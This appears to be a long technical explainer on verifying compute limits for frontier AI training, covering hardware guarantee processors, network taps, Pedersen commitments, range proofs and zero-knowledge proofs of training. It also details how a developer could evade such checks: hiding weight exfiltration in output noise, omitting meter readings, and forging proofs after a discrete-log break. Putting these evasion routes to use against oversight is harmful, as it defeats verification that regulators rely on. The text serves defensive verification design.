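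Under flexHEG, the developer must trust the guarantee processor with much more than a usage record, because the developer's training data and model weights pass through it. The keyholders must trust that the factory made the processor as designed and that the enclosure is intact. In the basic case, only a signed certificate leaves the enclosure, such as one confirming that the run stayed within its limit.

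Some optional features would reveal more to a rival. In one version, the guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority before connecting to each other, which reveals how many chips the developer is joining together and when. Another version avoids this request by having each processor look up its partners' public keys in a local table. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate if the signal stops. A keyholder that received these signals could count the chips and see when they failed. The developer could avoid this by having an on-site guarantee processor collect the signals and report only that none was missing.

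### Recording outside the chip

A third approach leaves the AI chips' work unprotected and checks a sample of it afterwards. Shavit (2023) introduced it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposing that each AI chip save a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would keep a full transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model, and would give inspectors only hashes of it.

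To check the transcript, the two sides would use a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both of them trust and that has no connection to the outside world (an *air gap*). The developer would load the transcript, and the cluster would confirm that it matched the hashes. The cluster would then repeat short segments of the training. Hardware noise makes an exact match unlikely, so it would accept a segment if the repeated weights W′ were close enough to the recorded weights W:

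‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for noise. The inspecting side would learn only whether the checks had succeeded.

This arrangement needs far less trusted hardware than monitoring every calculation would, because the cluster repeats only a small part of the run. But Shavit acknowledged that maintaining a cluster both sides trust might be quite challenging. The method also relied on the AI chips to save accurate hashes, and the published techniques for detecting a forged transcript were not yet secure.

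Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, move the recording off the chip. They use *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and place them on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how such taps would fit into a complete system:

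1. The taps hash the traffic in groups and send only the hashes to the inspecting side, here the keyholders. They add no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message.
2. The developer stores the traffic itself, along with the details needed to repeat the computing that produced it.
3. Later, the keyholders choose some of the hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching data to an air-gapped room inside its own data centre.
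4. At least three independent computers in the room check the data against the hashes and repeat the computing. The developer trusts one of them, the keyholders trust another and a third party trusts the third.
5. If the computers agree, a result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it could consist of just the hashes that the keyholders chose.

Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if these became cheap enough.

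### Watching the tap

The keyholders supply the tap, so the developer has reason to worry about what it sends out. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. In its simplest form, the splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own stored traffic and checks them against the copy, so it would notice anything extra.

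A compromised tap might still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the developer's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and changes its timing before sending it on. A second splitter returns a copy to the keyholders' device, which confirms that the developer hasn't altered the hashes. Because each side checks the other's equipment, both need to trust only the glass components.

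The computers in the room pose a similar problem, because repeating AI work quickly requires AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes giving each party a small, simple computer that passes the inputs to an ordinary AI chip and compares the output with the developer's claim. The AI chip never receives the claimed output, so it can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

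### What samples can miss

If a share p of the records is false and the keyholders check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, there is a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 1% of its records, regardless of the cluster's size. If the example developer hid a run in 8% of its records, 36 checks would give the same chance.

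The formula applies only to work that leaves a record, and taps at the edge of a data centre record only what goes in and out. A developer could train a model in secret and then try to get the finished weights out in disguise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of ordinary chatbot output, because repeated runs don't match exactly and the checkers have to tolerate small differences. A site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

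200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computing exactly, down to the last bit, would close this gap. Cankaya reports doing so for a language model with 4 billion parameters.

Taps on the cables between AI chips could detect the secret training itself. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at its edge. The taps between chips would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record in full.

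The keyholders have to trust that no other cable or radio signal leaves the building, although they and the developer don't need to trust each other's processors. A rival among the keyholders would receive a stream of hashes, which reveal nothing about the content, but it could count them. If the taps produced one hash for every fixed number of packets, the count would follow customer demand hour by hour. Sending hashes at a constant rate, with dummy ones at quiet times, would hide those changes in demand. Cankaya also suggests that the developer could label hashes as, say, chatbot answers or file downloads, so that the keyholders can choose better samples, but these labels would show a rival how the developer divides its chips between uses.

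The contents of the room are also far more sensitive than a usage record, since they include model weights and customers' conversations. Cankaya wants this much detail because a FLOP total can't show whether a developer is obeying rules on what its models may do. But if a rule concerns only the size of a run, the keyholders would be putting much more data at risk than they need to for their decision.

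### Whoever owns the building

All these designs put the hardware in a building that the developer owns or that its government can enter. The owner can spend months alone with a machine and use any equipment it likes. TEEs are especially exposed because their designers mainly wanted to keep out hostile software. Gloria Z calls extracting keys from the connections between chips "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting. In 2025, several research teams published attacks that defeated the memory encryption of Intel and AMD server processors by using inexpensive equipment on the memory connection. A developer that obtained an attestation key this way could sign whatever measurement the keyholders expected.

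The country that hosts the hardware worries instead that a foreign manufacturer has built in a *backdoor*, a hidden way to spy on the chip or switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A chip that openly stops working without foreign signatures would presumably face more suspicion than the H20, which was an ordinary commercial product.

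A manufacturer can't easily prove that it hasn't tampered with a chip. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged one by changing only the impurities that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. The change was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

### Open designs, joint inspection and redundant checks

One way to address the fear of backdoors is to publish the design of the parts most important for security. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the component that holds a chip's keys and checks its software at start-up. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra. Someone still has to check that the factory followed the design, and Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this by comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use *FPGAs*, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture.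 Because the buyer can vary the circuit's layout, a saboteur at the factory would find it hard to target.

Inspection by both sides can also deter tampering. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector could find afterwards, and that inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit's table shows that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit. Cankaya's system leaves less to inspect, because the parts that both sides have to trust are mainly fibres, splitters and enclosures. However, Petrie and Aarne mention that some seals used in the Cold War could apparently be defeated.

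Redundant checks remove the need to trust any one manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne consider putting three guarantee processors from different makers on each chip and using the majority result. Cankaya would release a result only if all the computers agree. Requiring unanimity protects the developer better, since a compromised computer can't release anything the others haven't produced. But that computer can still block every result, and it can leak one bit each time through whether it fails. The parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before investigating.

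People have built and used many of the parts, mostly for other purposes:

| Part | What exists | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | Commercial products, which researchers have attacked repeatedly | A threshold check against an owner with a state's resources |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use | An interlock that counts FLOP across a cluster |
| Sealed enclosure | Certified products for small cryptographic devices | An enclosure for chips that give off 1,200 watts |
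| Network tap | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tap whose output both sides check |
| Air-gapped check | CIVET, an arms-control system that analysed warhead measurements and gave inspectors only a yes or no | Repeating large AI workloads on computers from rival states |

Open hardware is already on the market, and Gloria Z notes that some Chromebooks contain it. Joint inspection has long been used in arms control, though not for AI chips. The redundant checks are the least proven of the replies. Cankaya and colleagues write that their design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly 2,500 times less than one of the 100-gigabit links the design would have to monitor. Other researchers, however, have built a switch that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second.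 Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

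## Zero-knowledge proofs over signed meter readings

Sealed machines like these measure how much computing the chips do and check the record against the threshold. A cryptographic proof can replace the check. The developer adds up the readings on any computer, then sends the keyholders a proof that the total is under the threshold. The keyholders still have to trust the meters. A more demanding kind of threshold proof would prove the training computation itself.

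### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, list the three properties it needs:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier.
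- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can convince an honest verifier, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the exchange tells the verifier only that the statement is true.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to her, and the prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover tells her whether she swapped them. He is right every time if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. She learns nothing else from his answers, not even which ball is red, because she already knew whether she had swapped them.

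Strictly speaking, a proof must be sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. If it is sound only against a prover with limited power, cryptographers call it an *argument*. The threshold proof below is an argument, so its soundness depends on some calculation being too hard for the developer.

### Commitments that add up

A hash can seal a number, but nobody can combine the hashes of 3 and 4 into a hash of 7. A *Pedersen commitment* allows this kind of addition. To commit to a reading m, the meter picks a random number r and calculates

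C = g^m × h^r.

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the meter keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large public prime. Multiplying two commitments gives

(g^m₁ × h^r₁) × (g^m₂ × h^r₂) = g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂),

because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The result is a commitment to m₁ + m₂, and anyone can calculate it without knowing either reading.

The threshold proof uses this property as follows:

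1. Each meter commits to its reading and signs the commitment. It gives the developer the reading, the random number, the commitment and the signature.
2. The developer sends the keyholders only the signed commitments. They check the signatures and multiply the commitments together, which produces a commitment to the total M.
3. The keyholders divide g^T by this result, where T is the threshold. They now have a commitment to T − M, the allowance that the run has not used.
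4. The developer proves that T − M is not negative.

Suppose three meters read 3, 4 and 2, and the threshold is 10. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep remainders after division by 47.

| Reading | Random number | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944 | 17 |
| 4 | 7 | 2⁴ × 3⁷ = 34,992 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 2² × 3⁸ = 26,244 | 18 |

The keyholders see 17, 24 and 18. The product of these numbers is 7,344, which leaves a remainder of 12. That remainder is a commitment to the total, since 2⁹ × 3²⁰ also leaves 12.

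Next they calculate 2¹⁰, which leaves 37, and divide it by 12. Dividing by 12 here is the same as multiplying by 4, because 12 × 4 = 48, which leaves 1. The result is 37 × 4 = 148, which leaves 7. The 7 is a commitment to 10 − 9 = 1, but the keyholders can't tell that from the 7 alone, because it could be a commitment to any number from 0 to 22, depending on the random number used.

### Proving that the remainder is not negative

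In this arithmetic, the powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 23 steps, so an exponent of −1 has the same effect as 22. If the total had been 11, the developer would have exceeded the allowance by 1 but could have made this look like 22 unused units.

The developer therefore has to prove that the hidden number lies between 0 and an upper limit, say 15. This is a *range proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two limits. The developer could not give this proof for a total of 11, because 10 − 11 = −1 is equivalent to 22, which is outside the range. But a total of 18 would pass, because 10 − 18 = −8 is equivalent to 15, which is within it. Real systems prevent this by using a circle with around 2^256 steps, far more than any sum of genuine readings could reach.

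A range proof can use binary digits, or bits. Four bits can express every whole number from 0 to 15 and no others. The developer commits separately to each bit of the number (0001 for 1) and proves that the bits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the number in the keyholders' commitment. It also has to prove that each committed value b is a bit, which it does by showing that b × (b − 1) = 0, an equation true only for 0 and 1.

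A proof that handles each bit separately gets long. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) shortens it by merging all the conditions into one equation about two lists of numbers, then repeatedly folding the lists in half. A 32-bit number takes five folds. The finished proof contains 19 values of about 32 bytes each, including two from each fold.

In the basic version, the verifier has to send fresh random numbers at each stage. The prover can instead calculate these numbers by hashing the exchange so far, which lets it send one finished proof to all five keyholders. This step is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the Bulletproofs paper had a critical flaw in its description of the step, and Bünz and colleagues now warn that a dishonest prover can prove false statements if the hash leaves out the statement itself. They recommend using an established software library.

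### Size and cost at 10^26 FLOP

The threshold is an 87-bit number if the meters count single FLOP. If they count in units of 10^18 FLOP, the threshold is 10^8 units, which takes 27 bits, so a 32-bit range proof is large enough.

Bünz and colleagues measured a 32-bit proof at 610 bytes. On one thread of a laptop processor slowed to 2 GHz, it took 15 milliseconds to produce and 2.4 to check. A 64-bit proof is about a tenth larger and takes less than twice the time. They designed these proofs to hide payment amounts in cryptocurrencies, where every participant may have to store and check millions of them. Later schemes such as *Bulletproofs++* are designed to make the proofs smaller and faster to check, but the original ones are already small enough for a quarterly report from a handful of developers.

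Checking the signatures would take longer than the proof. Checking one signature of a common type took 86 microseconds on the same laptop, so 100,000 would take about nine seconds. If each chip in the example cluster signed a reading every day for 29 days, checking all 2.9 million signatures would take about four minutes.

Coarse units cause rounding errors. Each example chip takes 2,500 seconds to do 10^18 FLOP, which is one unit, so it does about 35 units a day. If every meter rounded down every day, the total could be almost 3% too low, enough to hide a run slightly over the threshold. The meters could carry the remainder over to the next day or use smaller units. Units of 10^12 FLOP would make the threshold a 47-bit number, still within the range of a 64-bit proof.

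### The assumption behind the proof, and 2026

The proof is sound only if the developer can't solve the *discrete logarithm problem*, which here means finding the number a such that h = g^a. In the small example, a is 19, and anyone can find it by trying every exponent. A developer that knew a could open a commitment as more than one value. For example, the keyholders' combined commitment of 12 opens as a total of 9 with the random number 20, but also as a total of 5 with the random number 19.

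Bünz and colleagues derive g and h by hashing a public seed, so that nobody can choose them already knowing a. But the whole regime would share g and h, so a developer that worked out the value of a could forge every later proof without leaving a sign in the commitments.

Modern systems replace the remainders with points on an *elliptic curve*, a form of arithmetic that was supposed to give the same security with much shorter numbers. Events in late 2026 have cast doubt on this. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its notice mentioned recent discoveries that affect some systems now in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased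 models, both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected systems, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. Researchers expect the attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

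Outsiders suspect that the discovery affects elliptic curves. Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that it does, but that it does not affect RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, whom Tsai also quotes, advised people to assume that both are affected. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reports unconfirmed speculation that the method would attack an N-bit curve in 2^(N/3) steps, instead of the roughly 2^(N/2) thought to be needed.

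The Bulletproofs software uses a 256-bit curve. If the rumour is true, its security has fallen from 128 bits to about 85, which makes an attack trillions of times easier. Cook puts the energy cost of breaking 85 bits at around $100 million, with estimates from $10 million to $1 billion. Few criminals could pay that, but the example developer has already spent about $3 billion on chips, and one successful attack would let it forge proofs indefinitely. A 384-bit curve would restore 128-bit security against this attack.

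Other results make longer curves look like a temporary fix. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers at Bochum released a method in late October for solving the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves in *subexponential* time. Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, examines another subexponential method from 24 November and asks whether it really breaks a widely used type of signature. "Subexponential" describes how the work an attack requires grows as curves get longer. It means that each added bit adds less security, but it doesn't show that anyone can break a 256-bit curve today.

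A large enough quantum computer would break the assumption. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimated in March that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the 256-bit curve that the Bulletproofs software uses. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) cut the number of the most resource-intensive operations by about another 11%.

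A cryptographic break would hurt the keyholders more than the developer. A Pedersen commitment could hide any number, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the right one, provided the random numbers used are truly random. Stored commitments would therefore stay secret, whereas encrypted data stored today may be readable in ten years. The break would let a developer prove false statements, but only in proofs it produced after acquiring the attack.

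The parties could instead choose a commitment that is perfectly binding but not perfectly hiding. No commitment can be both. If a commitment is consistent with several numbers, a developer with enough computing power can open it to two different ones, whereas a rival with enough computing power can find the number by trying every possibility if only one fits. Bünz and colleagues describe a variant in which the developer also publishes g^r. This permanently ties the commitment to one number, but an attack on discrete logarithms would expose that number. They argue that a currency should prefer this variant because forged money is worse than lost privacy. A rival among the keyholders might well prefer it too, but the developer would not.

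Proofs based only on hashing don't rely on discrete logarithms. In a comparison by Bünz and colleagues, a proof from one such system, STARK, took over 200 kilobytes, which is still a small file, while their own took about one. However, hash commitments can't be added together, so the readings would have to be added inside the proof. The meters would also need post-quantum signatures, since a developer that could forge a meter's signature wouldn't need to attack the proof.

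### Electricity bills

Electricity metering raised the same conflict years earlier. A utility that varies its prices by time of day needs to know when a household used electricity, but half-hourly readings can reveal when people are at home, when they eat and whether they are fasting. These privacy concerns put the compulsory rollout of smart meters in the Netherlands at risk.

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) showed that a utility can bill a household without seeing its meter readings. The meter signs a commitment to each reading and gives the household the numbers needed to open it. At the end of the month, the household calculates its own bill and sends it to the utility with a proof that it used the signed readings and the official prices.

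A simple public tariff requires no zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a household uses 6 units at a price of 3. The utility raises the commitment to 6 to the power of 3, which turns it into a commitment to 18. It does the same for every reading, multiplies the results and checks that the household's bill opens the product. AI meters could use the same method to convert units. If a meter counted clock cycles, the keyholders could raise each commitment to the power of the number of FLOP that type of chip does per cycle. The developer would still need a range proof at the end because, unlike the household, it wants to hide its total.

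Rial and Danezis built a working version. Proving a week's bill from 336 readings took 190 milliseconds in a web browser. They estimated that one processor core could check three weeks of readings from all 27 million British households in about 12 days. Their commitments used RSA-type numbers, which a quantum computer would break but the rumoured attack on elliptic curves would not. These numbers take up more space, so the proof for 1,000 readings was 125 to 250 kilobytes, compared with an estimated 20 kilobytes using an elliptic curve.

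The meter in this scheme only takes readings, commits to them and signs them. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for manufacturers, lists only a few cryptographic operations per reading. A simple meter is cheap and easier to inspect, and the utility can change its prices without modifying the meter. The keyholders could likewise lower the threshold without installing new firmware on 100,000 chips.

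The scheme is weak when the utility supplies the meter, because the utility could rig the meter's random number generator, predict every r and test each possible reading against the commitment. A rival that rigged an AI meter would have very few possible readings to test, since an example chip can do at most 86 units of 10^18 FLOP in a day. Rial and Danezis suggest having the meter sign plain readings instead. The household then makes its own commitments and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a matching signature. This takes more computing.

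### Every meter, and the right run

The proof shows that the signed readings in front of the keyholders add up to less than the threshold. The accuracy of those readings still depends on the meters.

The proof also doesn't show that the readings are complete. Suppose the example developer spreads a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over its 100,000 chips and leaves out the commitments from 25,000 of them. The remaining readings add up to 9.75 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer can correctly prove that this total is under the threshold. Rial and Danezis acknowledge that their scheme works only if the utility knows how many readings to expect, because a household could otherwise report fewer and pay less.

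The meters number each reading, so a gap in the sequence exposes a missing one. For meters that take readings at irregular times, one proposal is a signed count at the end of each period. Neither method detects a missing meter. For that, the keyholders need a register of every meter's public key. Someone also has to make sure that every chip in the building has a meter on the register, because a chip bought secretly and never registered would not appear in the proof.

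Incomplete readings are a problem mainly for proving upper limits. If the developer wants to show that *at least* 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP went to serving customers, leaving out meters only lowers the total it can prove. It would instead be tempted to count training compute as compute used to serve customers.

A chip may work on several runs in a day, so the developer has to divide its meter reading between them. The keyholders can use commitments to check that the parts add up to the full reading. If a meter reads 4, the developer can make one commitment to 3 for run A and another to 1 for run B, and the keyholders can check that the two multiply to the signed commitment. The developer then has to assign every unit of work to some run, but could still assign work to the wrong run or split one run into several.

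The meter would therefore have to sign a label for the run along with the amount. Rial and Danezis's meters already commit to a second, hidden value for each reading, such as the time of day, and an AI meter could use that value for the label. The AI meter would also have to get the label from a source the developer doesn't control, such as the flexHEG log that tracks data from chip to chip.

### What the number of commitments reveals

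Rial and Danezis prove that a dishonest utility learns only the bill and the number of readings. The number of readings is harmless for a household, because every household has one meter that takes 48 half-hourly readings a day. For a developer, it would reveal the number of chips. A rival could only estimate that number from the cluster's total, but could count the chips exactly if there were one signed commitment per chip, even though every reading was hidden.

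Developers can hide how many chips they have by padding their submissions with commitments to zero, which look like any other commitment. Every developer could then submit the same number, say 250,000. Checking that many signatures would take about 22 seconds at the laptop's speed. However, a meter has to sign the zeros too, or a developer could lower its total by adding its own commitments to negative amounts. Some meters would therefore need spare keys, and the register would no longer match the chips one to one.

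Combining the commitments before they leave the site hides more information. A sealed device in the data centre could check the signatures, the sequence numbers and the register, multiply the commitments and sign only the product, all without access to the readings themselves. One product for each rack of 72 chips would still leave about 1,400 commitments, from which a rival could easily estimate the size of the cluster. If a single commitment covered the whole cluster and reporting period, the keyholders would not learn the number of chips or the dates they ran. The keyholders would still have to trust the device to have left nothing out.

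The developer could instead prove in zero knowledge that it had included every registered meter, and keep the commitments, signatures and register to itself. This removes the need for a trusted device but requires much more computing. Bünz and colleagues took 19.5 seconds to prove a statement about a single SHA-256 hash. Checking a signature normally involves at least one hash, and at that speed, proving one hash for each of 100,000 meters would take one thread about 23 days.

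With any of these methods, the keyholders can no longer check the register against the number of chips in the building, because both numbers are secret. An inspector who is allowed to know the count would have to compare the two numbers and tell the keyholders only whether they match.

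## Zero-knowledge proofs of the training run itself

A range proof over meter readings is only as accurate as the meters. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would depend on them much less, because the developer proves that it carried out a particular sequence of calculations, which determines the number of FLOP. Balan and colleagues describe it as a way for a developer to show that it trained a model with a public algorithm, without revealing the data or the model.

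The hard part is proving that the calculations happened. Once the keyholders know which calculations took place, they can easily count the FLOP. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying an m × d matrix by a d × n matrix gives m × n results, each of which takes d multiplications and d additions, so the total is 2mdn FLOP. One multiplication in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has m = 2,048 and d = n = 16,384, which makes 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP. Adding up the operations in a training step and multiplying by the number of steps gives the total for the run.

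### Why proving is slow

To prove a calculation, the developer first writes it as a long list of equations, called *constraints*, and then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey from November, explains why proving a calculation takes so much longer than doing it. AI chips are fast because they work with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems use whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, these values total about 2.9 terabytes. The work fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the software handles one layer at a time.

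Rounding causes a further problem. GPUs round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Proof systems use exact arithmetic, where the order makes no difference. Most designs therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

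Rounding also rules out *Freivalds' algorithm*, a well-known shortcut for checking that a matrix C is the product of A and B. The algorithm picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B again, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. But the two calculations add numbers in different orders, so on a GPU, rounding can make their results differ even when C is correct.

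### How large the overhead is

The most widely quoted figure is a back-of-the-envelope estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) that zero-knowledge proofs take about 500,000 times as much computing as the work they prove. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one use of a 13-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, and the same chip normally produces 668 tokens a second with that model. Treating the 803 seconds as the time for one token gives a ratio of 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

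That figure is for inference, although later work has quoted it as an overhead for training. It also seems much too high. According to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds covered a text of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, which would reduce the overhead to about 260. This is probably too low, because a chip can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one token by token. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, processing 2,048 tokens takes 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, or about a third of a second at half the A100's peak speed, which would make the overhead around 2,400.

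Measurements of training are in the same range. According to the survey, proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, takes about 1,000 times the resources of the step itself. VeriLoRA covers a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. A newer system, VFT, proves a step of the same type in under a minute. For inference, the company Attestable reports proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second.

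| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a 2,048-token text | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one GPU |
| Attestable | Inference | 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token on one GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs |

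These systems ran on different hardware with different security levels, so the times show roughly how long the methods take but can't be used to rank them.

Even a 1,000-fold overhead would make proving a whole frontier run impractical. The example cluster takes 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and would need about 80 years to prove them all, or 40,000 years with a 500,000-fold overhead. A practical scheme can therefore prove only a small sample of the work. Balan and colleagues mention two earlier frameworks, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that checked randomly chosen parts of a training run.

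### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) apply sampling to the largest runs in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June. Their design relies heavily on Merkle trees. To build one, the developer hashes every item in a collection, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the developer to the whole collection. To show that an item belongs to it, the developer supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion items.

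The procedure has five parts:

1. **Committing to the plan.** Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists the size of every matrix, the rounding rules, the order of additions, the way the chips exchange data and the random seed that determines the order of the training data. The developer then publishes

   H(H(specification), root of the dataset, root of the initial weights).

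2. **The genesis proof.** An auditor, who could act for the keyholders, picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer performs one complete training step on them, starting from the initial weights, and proves that the result follows the specification. It can't prepare this result in advance because it doesn't know which items the auditor will pick.

3. **Hashing during training.** At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in each layer. The developer publishes these in a chain, where each link includes a hash of the one before, so it can't change an earlier step without changing all the later links.

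4. **Network anchors.** Network taps, or network cards that can attest to their own software, independently hash the traffic between servers. Without this record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

5. **Step proofs.** Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random number. It reveals the number only after signing the end of the chain, and the number determines which steps, tables and entries the developer has to prove. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the chosen steps on its GPUs and proves that the sampled entries are correct and match both the chain and the recorded traffic.

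The proofs come from a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs a program on private data and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker that uses values the developer supplies to recalculate only the sampled entries, without repeating the training step.

The checker deals with rounding by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers. Its constraints include the GPU's rounding rules, so the proof covers the calculation that the GPU actually performed. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. The GPU has to get exactly the same result when it repeats a step. GPUs normally vary the order of additions to save time, so the developer has to fix that order, which slows training.

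The developer also has to store many copies of the model's weights. One copy for a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. If the auditor can ask about any of 100,000 steps, the developer needs a thousand times as much storage, or has to recreate old steps exactly from occasional saved copies.

### Why 4,605 samples are enough

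The multiplication described earlier produces 2,048 × 16,384 results, or about 33.5 million. Checking all of them would take 5 × 10^13 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 of them, which takes about 7 × 10^9 constraints.

If 1% of the results are wrong, the formula used earlier for false records puts the chance of missing all of them at

0.99^4,605 ≈ 8 × 10^−21,

or roughly 10^−20. The number 4,605 comes from a standard approximation: dividing the natural logarithm of 10^20, which is 46.05, by 0.01. (The exact formula gives 4,583.) Catching an error rate of 0.1% with the same certainty would take about ten times as many samples.

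The 10^−20 applies to one table in one step that the auditor has chosen to check, and the auditor may not choose the false steps. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This is still a strong deterrent, and it is the better figure to quote for a whole run. A single false step in a run of 100,000 would escape a sample of that size 99% of the time.

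A developer that wants to exceed a compute limit has to falsify more than one step of the training run. To double its compute, it has to falsify a large part of the run.

### Enforcing a compute limit

Before training, the developer can also commit to a maximum number of FLOP. Each step proof then includes a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t,

and the checker accepts the proof only if F(t) is no higher than the maximum. This adds one addition and one comparison to a proof that may contain trillions of constraints.

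Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways to exceed the limit and argue that each is easy to detect:

- If the developer trains a *larger model* than it declared, the tables of weights will have the wrong shape, or the hashes of the layers won't fit together.
- If it uses *more data* than it declared, some steps will contain items that aren't in the committed dataset. With twice as much data, half of the random checks land on declared items, so seven checks have a 99% chance of finding an undeclared one. With ten times as much, two checks are enough.
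- If it trains for *more steps*, the taps will record more rounds of communication than there are links in the chain.

Checking only for these violations would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run. Proving 500 to 1,000 complete steps would cost an estimated $7 million to $14 million.

The list leaves out an easier way to cheat, which is to start from an existing model. The developer commits to the initial weights, but the basic design does not prove they were random. They could come from an undeclared run, which would reset the count just as a smuggled copy could in the flexHEG design. The paper mentions proving where the initial weights came from as a future upgrade. One way would be to generate them from a public random seed, so the checker could reproduce them.

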